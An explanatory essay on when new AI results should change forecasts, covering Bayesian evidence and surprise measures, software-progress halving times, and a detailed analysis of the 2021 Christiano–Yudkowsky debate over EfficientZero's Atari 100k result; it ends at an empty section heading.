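# When a new AI result should change a forecast: surprising results and results that fit the usual rate of software progress

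## What it means for a result to be surprising

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve every year, partly because developers train new ones with more computing power. The rest of the improvement comes from software progress, which means better algorithms, data and training methods. Researchers track the overall improvement by scoring systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. When a system gets a striking score, forecasters have to decide whether it should change what they expect.

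Suppose a new paper reports a method that matches the best earlier score on a well-known benchmark with a quarter of the training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a system. A forecaster who had expected some milestone around 2032 reads the paper. Whether she should move that date depends on what she expected before she read it. If her forecast already assumed that a method of about this quality would arrive about now, the result matches her forecast and gives her no reason to move the date.

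A forecast here is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Someone who answers "2032" may mean that she gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2028, 50% before 2032 and 90% before 2045. Changing the forecast means moving probability from some dates to others. The dates usually depend on an account of how AI progress works, and most forecasters give some weight to more than one account. A new result can move the dates by changing how much weight each account deserves.

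### Putting software progress into numbers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, defines software progress by how much it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which that compute falls. If the old method took 100 units of compute to reach a score and the new one takes 25, the gain is 4. A developer can also still use 100 units and get a better system that would have taken 400 units with the old method. Researchers call those 400 units the "effective compute", which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

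The definition assumes that the gain is the same at every scale of training, which Epoch AI admits is a simplification. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (algorithmic progress is the more common name for software progress) points out a related ambiguity. How much more compute the algorithms of 2020 would need to match the performance of 2024 may differ from how much less the algorithms of 2024 need to match the performance of 2020. The measured speed of progress also depends on the target. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured the fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu showed that a different target score can change the measured speed by a factor of ten. So the "fourfold" gain in the imaginary paper describes only one benchmark at one score.

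Many researchers express the speed of software progress as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. If the halving time is h months, the yearly factor is 2 to the power 12/h:

| Halving time | Yearly efficiency gain | Time to a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 32 months |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 18 months |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 16 months |

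The last column is there because a fourfold gain is just two halvings. With a halving time of 8 months, a paper that beats a sixteen-month-old method by a factor of four has done what an average sixteen months would do. If the method it beats is only three months old, the average would have been about 1.3×, and the paper is far ahead of it. (Epoch AI puts the actual rate for language models at several times a year, with very wide error bars.)

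### Rare results and surprising results

Warren Weaver argued in a 1948 article, "Probability, rarity, interest, and surprise", that a result can be improbable without being surprising. Almost any result is improbable if described in enough detail. A forecaster would have given a gain of exactly 4.17 a tiny probability, but she would have given 4.16 and 4.18 tiny probabilities too, so she has no reason to be surprised when the gain turns out to be 4.17.

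Weaver's remedy was to compare the probability of what happened with the probability that the outcome could be expected to have. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, the surprise index of outcome i is

Sᵢ = (p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …) / pᵢ

The sum in the numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs. Each outcome's probability pⱼ is weighted by its chance of occurring, which is also pⱼ, so the terms are squared. When N outcomes are equally likely, the numerator and denominator are both 1/N and the index is 1, however large N is. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs of a person picked at random. Almost everybody has two, so the sum is close to 1, and the index for any other number of legs is large.

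Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% probability that next year's best gain on a benchmark will be below 4×, 9% that it will be between 4× and 10×, and 1% that it will be above 10×. The squares of these probabilities sum to about 0.82. Dividing that sum by the probability of each outcome gives an index of about 82 for a gain above 10× and about 9 for a gain between 4× and 10×. A weakness of this measure is that it depends on how she divides up the outcomes. If she splits the lowest band into nine narrower ones, each with a probability of 10%, the index for a gain above 10× drops from 82 to about 10, although she still gives that outcome a probability of 1%.

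Philosophers have asked what, besides improbability, makes a fact surprising. Baras and Na'aman argue in *What Makes Something Surprising?* that a fact surprises someone to the extent that it is both unexpected and significant to that person, whether for personal, moral, epistemic or aesthetic reasons. For example, readers had no reason to expect that the paper's abstract would contain exactly 190 words, but the number doesn't matter to them, so it doesn't surprise them. If Baras and Na'aman are right, a forecaster's surprise at an AI result partly reflects how much she cares about AI, which makes it a poor guide to how far she should move a forecast.

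Baras and Na'aman also hold that surprise is out of place when the person should have seen the event coming. In their example, someone comes home on her birthday, sees her friends' bicycles parked outside the building, doesn't realize what they mean, and is amazed to find a party in her apartment. A forecaster is in much the same position if she accepts a halving time of 8 months but is amazed by a fourfold gain after 16 months, because she never worked out what her own forecast implied.

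For forecasting, it is more useful to define surprise more narrowly, as how improbable a result was under the forecast one held before seeing it. Even under this definition, surprise alone does not determine whether the forecast should change.

### Surprise and evidence

Evidence is a matter of comparison between accounts. Call two accounts of AI progress A and B, and call the new result E. Write P(A) for the probability of A before the result, P(A|E) for its probability afterwards, and P(E|A) for the probability of the result if A is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes this form:

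P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E|A) / P(E|B)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds of A against B before the result, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Their product is the odds after the result.

I. J. Good, Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, describes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) how Turing used the same multiplication to break codes. Turing called the multiplier the "factor in favour of a hypothesis", and statisticians now call it the Bayes factor. Turing worked with its logarithm, the weight of evidence, so that he could add instead of multiply. He measured it in decibans, a unit named by analogy with the decibel. One deciban is a factor of about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change in the evidence that human intuition can detect.

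A result can surprise everyone without helping a forecaster decide which of two accounts is right. If a fourfold gain had a probability of 5% under both account A and account B, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing the gain doesn't change the odds between them. The forecaster still has a new fact to include, because the better method now exists and any later forecast starts from it.

In the other case, the gain had a probability of 60% under A and 20% under B. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the result triples the odds of A even though it is not very surprising under either view. Someone who thought A and B equally likely would have given it a probability of 40%. That forecaster moves from even odds to 3 to 1, or 75% for A. One who began with odds of 1 to 4 for A ends at 3 to 4, which raises the probability of A from 20% to about 43%.

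A result that is improbable under every account being considered can still matter, because it may point to an account that nobody had taken seriously. Suppose the forecaster gives A and B 49% each and leaves 2% for a third account, C, under which the fourfold gain had a probability of 50%. After the result, the probability of C rises to about 17%. The philosopher Paul Horwich made a similar proposal, that surprising facts cast doubt on one's beliefs about the circumstances. Baras and Na'aman mention his proposal and reject it as a theory of surprise, but it works better as advice about evidence. When a result looks very unlikely, the forecaster can look for an account that would have made it likely and ask how plausible that account was before the result.

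How surprising a result is under account A limits how strongly it can favour a rival account. No account can give a result a probability above 100%, so a result with a probability of 5% under A can favour a rival by a factor of at most 20. The actual factor is often far lower. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good compares a fair die with a loaded one that shows a six on a third of its throws. He considers a run of throws with so many sixes that a fair die would produce as many or more only about once in 1,670 attempts. The Bayes factor in favour of the loaded die is only about 100, because the loaded die was not certain to produce such a run.

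The philosopher Ian Hacking made the comparison into a principle, the law of likelihood. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases it as saying that data support one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. Hacking later doubted that a ratio of a given size means the same thing in every application. The paper accepts that this is a problem but argues that calibrating the ratio can fix it. A Bayesian can partly answer Hacking's doubt, because a ratio of 3 triples the odds in any application.

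For AI, the more pressing difficulty is where the probabilities come from. A hypothesis about a die fixes the probability of every throw, but an account of AI progress usually doesn't fix the probability of a fourfold gain, so figures like 60% and 20% are somebody's judgement. I. J. Good thought the ratio of two probabilities is often easier to judge than the probabilities themselves. His example was a juror, who can have a fair idea which hypothesis makes the exact evidence more probable, even though that probability is tiny under either one. He also regarded ranges as more fundamental than sharp figures. If the gain had a probability between 40% and 70% under A, and between 10% and 30% under B, the ratio would be between 1.3 and 7. That range is wide, but all of it is above 1, so the result still favours A.

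### Results that fit the trend

Most results are not striking, but they are still evidence. With Good's die, a six doubles the odds that the die is loaded. The fair die shows some other number five times in six and the loaded die only four times in six, so each throw that isn't a six favours the fair die by a factor of 5/4. That is about one deciban, which is barely perceptible, but three such throws in a row almost cancel a six.

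A result on trend works the same way. Suppose a year without any large jump has a probability of 90% if progress is steady and 70% if jumps are common. Such a year favours the steady account by 9 to 7, so a forecaster who gave that account a probability of 50% should raise it to about 56%. A year with a large jump has a probability of 10% on the steady account and 30% on the other, so it should instead lower her probability from 50% to 25%. The uneventful year therefore raises her confidence in the steady account much less than a large jump would lower it. An uneventful year is no evidence only if both accounts make it equally likely. This is nearly the case if large jumps come once in several decades, because a year without one is then close to certain on either account.

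The figures balance. Before the year began, the forecaster at even odds gave an uneventful year a probability of 80%. An 80% chance of ending at 56.25% and a 20% chance of ending at 25% average out to exactly 50%, which is where she started. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general rule that name. In symbols, for any hypothesis H and possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

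The left-hand side is the forecaster's current probability for H, and the right-hand side is the average of the probabilities they could hold after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, then failing to see E must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were thought to take care to appear virtuous. A forecaster makes the same mistake by counting every large jump in AI as proof that jumps are common and every quiet year as a sign that one is building up.

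A forecaster who believes in a halving time of 8 months should expect a fourfold gain about every 16 months. If she also knows that each gain will impress her so much that she brings her forecast dates forward by a year, her current dates are too late and she should move them now. After that, a fourfold gain at the expected time slightly confirms her forecast but gives her no other reason to change it.

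She can still expect that she will probably become a little more confident. Someone who holds the steady account should expect this in most years, provided she accepts that a bad year would make her much less confident. The constraint applies to the average change, which depends on the size of each possible change as well as its direction.

As a companion to this rule, Turing found that the average factor in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. If the die is fair, one throw in six doubles the odds that it is loaded and the other five multiply them by 4/5, and 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. So the odds on a false hypothesis usually fall a little and occasionally rise a lot. A single result can strongly favour an account of AI progress that is quite mistaken, which is a reason to score accounts over many results.

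Forecasters can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the fourfold gain because they use different probabilities. Some estimate how long each result would have taken at the field's usual yearly rate of progress, and change their forecast only if that estimate is far from the time that actually passed. Others think large jumps are normal in AI development, and expect forecasts based on smooth trends to miss the most important developments.

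## The case for judging results by the usual rate of progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defends the first of these views. He predicts a field's progress by looking at how well its methods work now and how fast they have been improving. In November 2021 he debated this approach in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They disagreed about EfficientZero, a new system that had learned to play Atari video games with very little practice. At first, Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. Christiano replied that it was possibly surprising, but never very surprising.

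His view allows for jumps, but a giant jump surprises him when many people have been making slow, steady progress on a problem, and he does not expect such jumps to account for most of the progress. He also expects many people to work on any problem that is worth a lot of money. He offered both as claims about what typically happens. If they are right, the most valuable kinds of AI will develop in crowded fields, where past improvement is a good guide to the next few years.

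### The Atari benchmark and EfficientZero

EfficientZero is a reinforcement learning system, meaning that it learns by trial and error from rewards such as points in a game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games. The system learns each game separately and from scratch, with 100,000 steps of practice. Each step lasts four video frames, so this is about two hours of play. The human players whose scores are used for comparison also had about two hours to get used to each game. The benchmark leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to explore for a long time before finding any reward.

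Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a common scale:

normalized score = (system's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0 on this scale and the human standard is 1. EfficientZero had a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160 over the 26 games. The previous best system, SPR ("self-predictive representations"), had a mean of 0.704 and a median of 0.415. EfficientZero's mean was therefore 2.7 times SPR's, and its median was 2.8 times SPR's. Ye and colleagues described these scores as "170% and 180% better", which Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who took part in the exchange, at first read as 1.7 and 1.8 times the previous best.

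EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a system DeepMind published in 2019. MuZero turns the screen images into an internal state, a list of numbers that summarizes the game situation. It predicts how each possible action would change that state and what reward would follow, and searches through sequences of actions for a good one. MuZero learns to make these predictions only from the rewards and from its own estimates of future rewards and good moves. Two hours of practice contain few rewards, so MuZero has little to learn from.

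Ye and colleagues made three changes. The most important was the consistency loss, which trains the system to reduce the difference between the state it predicted and the state it computes from the next real image. Each step then provides hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of a single reward. They also had the system predict the total reward over the next few steps rather than the exact moment of each reward. In Pong, it is easy to foresee that a player who doesn't move will miss the ball, but hard to predict the frame in which the point will be lost. Finally, they changed how the system learns from old practice games, which a weaker version of it had played. The older the game, the fewer of its recorded rewards the training uses, and a new search estimates the rest.

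Ye and colleagues then ran ablations, experiments that each remove one component. Without the consistency loss, the median fell from 1.160 to 0.340, below SPR's. It fell to 0.552 without the prediction of total reward and to 0.836 without the correction for old games.

The consistency loss closely resembles the one in SPR, which also trained its internal states to predict later ones. An explanatory essay, also called *EfficientZero*, sums up the system as "MuZero plus SPR". Christiano understood it the same way. He guessed that an academic asked beforehand about combining SPR with MuZero's search would have predicted large gains and explained that MuZero was hard to implement. Beth Barnes, another participant, found the consistency loss so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind had not already tried it.

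### From scores to practice needed

A score 2.7 times as high does not mean that a system learns 2.7 times as efficiently. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, explains that an extra point may be easy to get in one game and hard in another, and that nobody knows whether twice the score means playing twice as well in any useful sense. The amount of practice is easier to interpret. He defines a method's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples (steps of practice) it needs to reach a fixed score. Yudkowsky likewise asked how many frames the previous best system would need to catch up with EfficientZero, and Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit.

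Ye and colleagues had not trained the older systems until they caught up, so the participants had to guess how much more practice those systems would need. Yudkowsky passed on an estimate from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that MuZero would need about four times as much. Gwern assumed the scores were still rising roughly in proportion to practice. With the same amount of practice, the new system had reached 190% of the human standard and MuZero about 50%, a ratio of 3.8.

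On that assumption, the ratio of practice equals the ratio of scores, so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption. Shah pointed out that learning curves for Atari often flatten. If MuZero's curve flattened before reaching EfficientZero's score, the true factor would be larger, and it would be infinite if MuZero never reached that score. Christiano suspected that the gain was more than 4×. But the estimate compares EfficientZero with MuZero, and SPR had a better score than MuZero. Comparing EfficientZero with SPR on the same assumption gives only 2.7×.

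A few games also have a large effect on the averages. EfficientZero scored 406.5 points in Breakout, against a human score of 30.5, a normalized score of about 14. Without Breakout, its mean over the other 25 games is about 1.42 and SPR's is about 0.71, so the ratio of their means falls from 2.7 to 2.0. The median depends on Pong and Qbert, which are in the middle when the games are ranked by EfficientZero's normalized score. If EfficientZero had SPR's scores on those two games, its median would be about 0.60 instead of 1.16.

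### How far the result was above the earlier pace

Christiano accepted Gwern's 4× for the sake of argument and asked how it compared with earlier years. He guessed that MuZero was a 2× improvement over the best method from a year earlier, which was perhaps a 4× improvement over the one before it. By these estimates, the yearly gains were 4×, 2× and 4×.

Counted in doublings, these gains are two, one and two. The first two years averaged one and a half doublings, or about 2.8× a year, so the third year's gain was half a doubling above that average. EfficientZero therefore needed about 30% less practice than a system that had improved at the average rate. Christiano said that, on these figures, the progress was not "mindblowing".

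The gap shrinks further if SPR replaces MuZero as the previous best, because a better system in 2020 makes that year's gain larger and the 2021 gain smaller. If SPR needed a fifth less practice than MuZero, the gains would be 4×, 2.5× and 3.2×, and the last would be close to the average of the other two.

The first two numbers in the series are Christiano's guesses, but the published scores allow a rough check. SimPLe, the system that came with the benchmark, appeared in March 2019, SPR in July 2020 and EfficientZero around the start of November 2021, so the two steps took about 16 months each. The median score rose at a steady pace, by a factor of 2.9 in the first step and 2.8 in the second. The mean rose by a factor of 1.6 and then 2.7, which looks like an acceleration. So part of the disagreement about EfficientZero depends on which average people use.

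Christiano also compared the scores game by game. He treated the results as three equally spaced points: SimPLe, then the better of MuZero and SPR, then EfficientZero. He looked for games in which EfficientZero had improved by more than 30% and at least 50% faster than in the previous step, and counted 8 of 27. (The benchmark has 26 games, and his list has nine names, two of them marked "almost".) His count seems low. If the thresholds apply to raw points, Alien, Assault and Demon Attack also pass, for a total of twelve. However, EfficientZero scored lower than SPR in seven games. Christiano later added that a small count was not an argument against calling the progress big.

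He thought it more important that the old record had been easy to beat, because someone could have beaten it just by combining the earlier methods. The published scores support this. Taking the better of MuZero and SPR on each game gives a mean of about 0.91, well above SPR's 0.704. EfficientZero's mean is still twice that combined mean, so the weakness of the old record explains only part of the gain.

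### What makes a jump more or less likely

Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view had to "defy or excuse" a jump of this size. Christiano answered that the probability of a fourfold gain in one year depends on the field and the project. A jump is less likely if earlier progress was slow, or if many people had already worked on the problem and aimed directly at the same measure of success. A small team that is mostly interested in something else will also seldom set a record by a wide margin. Each of these factors changes the probability gradually, and none reduces it to zero.

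Most of what he knew about Atari 100k made a jump more likely. Progress had been fast, and the benchmark was only about two years old. SPR came from a small academic group, and DeepMind had not designed MuZero for so little practice. Ye and colleagues targeted the benchmark directly and made the effort to implement MuZero's search, which the academic groups had not done.

Christiano said EfficientZero's result would have surprised him if DeepMind had made a serious attempt in 2020 to learn these games from little practice and had failed to make much progress. In that case, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress, and EfficientZero's gain would have been well above what he expected even from a successful project. Without such an attempt, he thought that jumps like this one probably made up more than 10% of the progress in the field.

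Nobody in the discussion knew how hard DeepMind had tried. Richard Ngo, another participant, noted that the company had put a lot of work into Atari, including Agent57, a system that played 57 games. Christiano replied that learning a game in two hours was among the less interesting problems about Atari, and he thought it about 50% likely that DeepMind agreed. Shah was confident that at least some people there disagreed. Barnes offered to ask a friend at the company. How surprised Christiano should have been depended on how hard DeepMind had tried, so his low estimate was provisional.

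Christiano's argument also depends on how crowded the field will be when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy. Yudkowsky asked whether his view required such AI to come from mainstream research rather than a neglected area, and Christiano agreed that it required something like that. He ranked some fields by how much work went into them, from EfficientZero's at the bottom, through language modelling in 2016 and computer vision in 2014, to language modelling and computer vision in 2021. He expected transformative AI to have far more work behind it than any of these, and at least a thousand times as much as EfficientZero. He therefore learns little about such a crowded field from a jump on a neglected benchmark.

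He would be "for real surprised" if the ideas in EfficientZero turned out to be crucial to making robots work, and that would count heavily against his view. Large, well-funded teams were already working on robots, and he was betting that a small outside group would not overtake them.

### Dorner's measurements

Christiano's series covers three years of one benchmark, but Dorner had published longer trends in February 2021, months before EfficientZero. He collected learning curves from earlier papers and used them to find how much practice each method needed to match a fixed score. For the median score across 57 Atari games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months. As with training compute, the figure depends on the target score. The doubling time was 11 months for matching DQN, the 2015 system that began this line of research, and 18 months for matching C51, a stronger system.

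If score rises in proportion to practice, EfficientZero fits this trend. Its 2.7× gain over SPR in 16 months implies a doubling time of about 11 months, and its 4× gain over MuZero, which was two years old, implies one of 12 months. The pace looks faster in Christiano's series because he counts MuZero as the state of the field only one year earlier. But if the learning curves flatten, so that SPR would have needed four times as much practice to match EfficientZero, the doubling time drops to 8 months, which is faster than any of Dorner's figures for Atari. Dorner said in 2021 that the improvement did not seem extremely far off the trend, although it was somewhat more than he would have expected that year. He also noted that the 26 games are easier than the full set.

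Dorner's data show that progress on Atari was uneven. Scores improved only marginally during the more than a year and a half between two leading methods, Dueling DDQN and C51. A new idea, predicting the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average, then led to a series of gains. Dorner counts each new paper as a measurement of the current record, even if the paper doesn't beat that record, so that the slow periods also affect his doubling times. A forecaster who uses such a trend should expect several ordinary results and an occasional large one.

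The trend also mixes different kinds of improvement. Researchers made Rainbow, a system from 2017, more than ten times as sample-efficient on a set of Atari games by changing its training settings, mainly so that it learned more often from each piece of experience. They could have done this earlier, but few people cared about learning from so little practice before 2019. A gain like this counts toward the trend just as a new discovery would, but researchers can't repeat it indefinitely. The usual rate for Atari therefore partly reflects how much attention researchers paid to the problem.

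### What happened after 2021

The essay *EfficientZero* predicted that others would soon beat the EfficientZero system, because a single paper had found three useful improvements without any deep new idea. Its author expected a gain of at least 25% in sample efficiency after about six months and at least 100% after about two years. A little over a year later, the author judged the forecast wrong so far, because EfficientZero still held the record.

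*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) presented another method, with a mean score of about 1.04, against 1.943 for EfficientZero in the same comparison. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raised EfficientZero's mean score by 23% and its median by 25% on 14 of the games, but it reused what the system had learned from other games, which gave the system more than two hours of experience in total.

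In May 2024, *MuDreamer* (2024) still listed EfficientZero as the best result. By July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) listed EfficientZero V2 as the best, a 2024 successor from a team that included three of the original authors. Many newer systems score lower than the original. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports mean scores between 0.54 and 1.25 for the five methods it compares. Several of these papers deliberately avoid the search that EfficientZero uses, so not all of them were trying to set a record. The papers also compare against different systems, which makes it hard to say exactly when EfficientZero lost first place. For example, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) measures new methods against a system called BBF, which the other papers leave out.

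If *MuDreamer* is right, the record stood for at least 30 months. At the pace of Christiano's series, which doubles every 8 months, sample efficiency should have improved about 13× in that time. Even the slowest of Dorner's Atari rates implies about 3×. Forecasts based on the usual rate were therefore further off in this period than they were for the 2021 jump. Over the whole period from SPR to May 2024, a gain of 2.7× means a doubling time of 32 months, and a gain of 4× means 23 months. Someone who had moved their forecasts forward in 2021, expecting the jump to continue, would have done even worse.

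Part of the explanation may be that little was left to gain. EfficientZero came close to DQN's scores with 500 times less practice. The essay pointed out that another 500-fold cut in practice would mean matching humans after less than thirty seconds of play, which is hardly enough time to work out the rules. Dorner had found a similar absurdity in a simulated walking task, where his trend implied that within six and a half years a system would learn from a single sample. The essay also predicted that researchers would move on to systems that learn many tasks, and its author later judged that they had. If so, fewer people were trying to beat EfficientZero, and on Christiano's view progress should slow when people stop trying.

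### Choosing the reference class

This explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, as did Christiano's treatment of the jump itself. A forecaster calculates the usual rate from a set of past cases, called a reference class. If she chooses the class after seeing the result, she may be able to make almost any result look normal. The table below shows what different reference classes imply for the 16 months between SPR and EfficientZero.

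| Past record | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Expected gain in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Dorner, Atari games | 10–18 months | 1.9–3.0× |
| Dorner, simulated robots, learning from images | 4–9 months | 3.4–16× |
| Dorner, simulated robots, learning from exact positions | 5–24 months | 1.6–9.2× |
| Christiano's two earlier years | 8 months | 4.0× |

A gain of 2.7× is near the top of the range for Atari, but below even the slowest trend for robots that learn from images. A gain of 4× is above the range for Atari and equals the average for Christiano's series. The Atari row is the natural choice because it covers the same kind of game and Dorner published it before the result. At the slowest rate in that row, a fourfold gain would take 36 months, so EfficientZero came at most 20 months early.

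The choice of rate matters less than the judgement about how much people work on a problem. Yudkowsky complained that if EfficientZero hardly counted against Christiano, then most of the smooth trends that seemed to support Christiano should hardly count either, because few of those benchmarks were profitable. This is a fair point, since anyone who sets aside jumps on neglected benchmarks also has to set aside steady progress on them. Christiano answered that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and that anyone who cites the jumps should also count the many papers that improve a record only modestly. His answer works only if we can tell which problems people work on a lot without looking at how smoothly the results improved.

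A forecaster can look up some of the relevant facts before a result arrives, such as the number of papers on a benchmark, the size of the teams and the money behind them. With EfficientZero, though, Christiano brought up most of these afterwards, and he doubted that Yudkowsky would trust his judgements in hindsight. He also conceded that the result was evidence for Yudkowsky's view if that view spread its probability only slightly more widely than his own.

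The best reply to the objection was Christiano's offer to state predictions in advance. He was willing to bet on progress in language models, computer vision, translation and industrial robots, and on which company would achieve something first. When Yudkowsky asked about 2024, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have fully self-driving cars by then. His median forecast for translation was a real-time service about as good as an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. Predictions like these fix the reference class before anyone knows the result. They also let others score his account over many results, so he cannot explain away each miss separately. He had made no such prediction for Atari 100k, so EfficientZero could not test his account in this way.

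Christiano expected to do better than Yudkowsky on practically any category of prediction they could specify. Yudkowsky said he found it hard to name a future event that Christiano would have a strong opinion about. He admitted that his own view had the same difficulty, because it implies that most of the future is not very predictable.

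## The case for expecting large jumps

Yudkowsky thinks that general intelligence needs several pieces that do little until enough of them are in place. He compares progress to adding a gear to a machine that then begins to move, perhaps slowly at first, rather than to turning up a dial by 50% and having everything happen 50% faster. If he is right, past rates of improvement are a poor guide to when the last piece will arrive or how much will follow from it.

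### A large gain on a central method

His first argument was that some methods matter much more than others. He regarded MuZero as the central method of its time for approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He therefore thought Christiano had to "defy or excuse" a big improvement on MuZero, but might not have to do so for a jump on some peripheral task.

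The argument works only if the jump is large. Yudkowsky first assumed that EfficientZero was a ten- to hundredfold improvement. Holden Karnofsky, another participant, asked whether a gain of only fourfold would contradict Christiano's view at all. Yudkowsky agreed that it wouldn't, because a fourfold gain over two years is the usual rate of software progress.

He kept the general argument and thought that a tenfold gain in the training speed of very large networks could start the kind of abrupt change he expects. He thought it more likely to start with an innovation that made a previously impossible step possible, even if only with a great deal of computing power. In the scenario he was drafting, a company publishes a method that looks like a 20% improvement but matters more because it lets a system keep learning while in use, which had not worked before.

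Christiano disagreed that MuZero was central. Learning quickly to predict Atari frames has almost no economic value, and he thought only someone with Yudkowsky's theory of AI would call it the most AGI-like direction. So the first argument depends on knowing which methods are central, and forecasters who decide this after seeing a jump make the same mistake as those who choose a reference class after the fact.

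### Frontiers that few people work on

The second argument is a reply to Christiano's explanation of EfficientZero, which was that the gain was available only because hardly anyone had worked on the problem since MuZero. Yudkowsky replied that even if that is true, the research that finally produces AGI may be just as neglected, so there may be a jump there too.

He thinks researchers and investors can overlook a promising direction for a very long time. In 2021 he guessed that about 300 programmers worldwide were working on machine translation, and that most were applying old techniques to new languages or looking for a small change that would beat a record by 1.2%. He also pointed to the software industry between 1980 and 2000, when small teams beat large corporations.

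DeepMind's history gives him some support. Barnes's friend at DeepMind told her that the company had tried the idea behind EfficientZero's consistency loss before it was interested in learning from little practice. The idea hadn't helped, and DeepMind seems to have ignored it for a while. But DeepMind published a similar method at about the same time as EfficientZero and tested it on harder tasks than Atari, so the outside team was not far ahead.

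Yudkowsky's main example of a neglected frontier was human evolution. For millions of years, general intelligence didn't make our ancestors the fastest animals. An investor who wanted faster cheetahs would have copied falcons and ignored humans. Humans became intelligent enough to build cars only very late, and by then no other species could catch up. If AI develops the same way, the money will go to the equivalent of cheetahs, such as factory robots, while a less profitable line of research leads to AGI.

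Christiano conceded that the human takeover looks more like Yudkowsky's account than his own. He thought the analogy to AI failed because companies copy their rivals' successes and pool resources, which natural selection can't do. Large coalitions usually beat small ones, and he expected this to hold for AI.

His main reply was that a research area gets more crowded as its economic value rises. Slightly weaker predecessors of an AI system that could transform the economy would already be worth a great deal, especially for automating AI research, and he expected this to begin years before the transformation. Investors would notice, and some would bet on methods that were not yet profitable. He said that if MuZero had been within a factor of four of being useful for tasks people care about, a lot of people would have been extremely excited. By the time the stakes are very high, many teams will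 have taken the easy gains, so the remaining jumps should be smaller.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most about how valuable AGI's weaker predecessors will be. Christiano expects a mediocre version of AGI to be very valuable, while Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence may earn little until a lot of it has accumulated. If Yudkowsky is right, the money will come too late to make progress gradual.

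Even if Christiano is right, his reply depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When a startup beats a large company, someone can say either that the industry was crowded or that the startup's niche was empty. Investment also can't change which algorithms exist, as Rob Bensinger pointed out in another of these discussions. If there is a compact method for human-level scientific reasoning, a larger number of researchers would probably find it sooner, but the jump would be smaller only if they found weaker versions first.

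### Innovations that barely show on a graph

Yudkowsky's third argument was that an innovation can be necessary for everything that comes later even if it barely changes a performance graph. His example was the restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network that researchers used as a building block to train networks with more layers. He doubted that it had much effect on any graph, but thought it got people asking what makes a deep network trainable, which led to the techniques that later networks depend on. Christiano didn't think this particular step was important.

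He agreed with the general point, though, and offered a better example. In his opinion, the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is not very visible on a graph of translation quality over time. But he drew the opposite lesson, that if a fundamental idea has only a modest effect when it first appears, a forecaster can predict performance without deciding which ideas are fundamental.

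Extending the graph works for anything it measures, but less well for an ability that no benchmark tests yet, such as the continuous learning in Yudkowsky's scenario. A forecaster who relied on the graph there would correctly predict a 20% improvement but miss the new ability, which matters more.

### Smooth graphs from small fields

Finally, Yudkowsky complains that if EfficientZero doesn't count against Christiano because its field was small, smooth trends from equally small fields shouldn't count for him either. One example is a graph of benchmark records that Yudkowsky had shared a few weeks earlier as slight evidence for Christiano.

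Bayes' rule makes this fourth argument quite strict. Suppose Christiano's account and Yudkowsky's both give a 30% probability to a large jump on a neglected benchmark. Then both give a 70% probability to no large jump, and neither outcome favours either account. If they give different probabilities, either outcome favours one account over the other.

### The cost of a wide distribution

Christiano's second main reply was that anyone who gives more probability to large jumps must give less to ordinary outcomes, because probabilities add up to 100%. Yudkowsky therefore couldn't strengthen his case much by citing occasional events that Christiano had given a 10% chance, unless he could give them a higher chance without making much worse predictions in the other 90% of cases.

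The earlier figures show how much he would lose. They put the chance of a large jump in a given year at 10% on the steady account and 30% on the jumpy one. Each jump therefore multiplies the odds of the jumpy account by 3, and each uneventful year multiplies them by 7/9. After ten years with one jump, the combined factor is 3 × (7/9)⁹, or about 0.31, which favours the steady account by roughly 3 to 1. With two jumps in ten years, the factor is about 1.2, which slightly favours the jumpy account. The break-even point is just under one jump every five years.

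Yudkowsky accepted this. He wrote that even very uneven progress has to look slow almost all the time, so if his account is right, Christiano should still gain a little in most weeks, and Yudkowsky should win back more every year or two. So the question is how often large jumps occur.

### AI Impacts' study of past technologies

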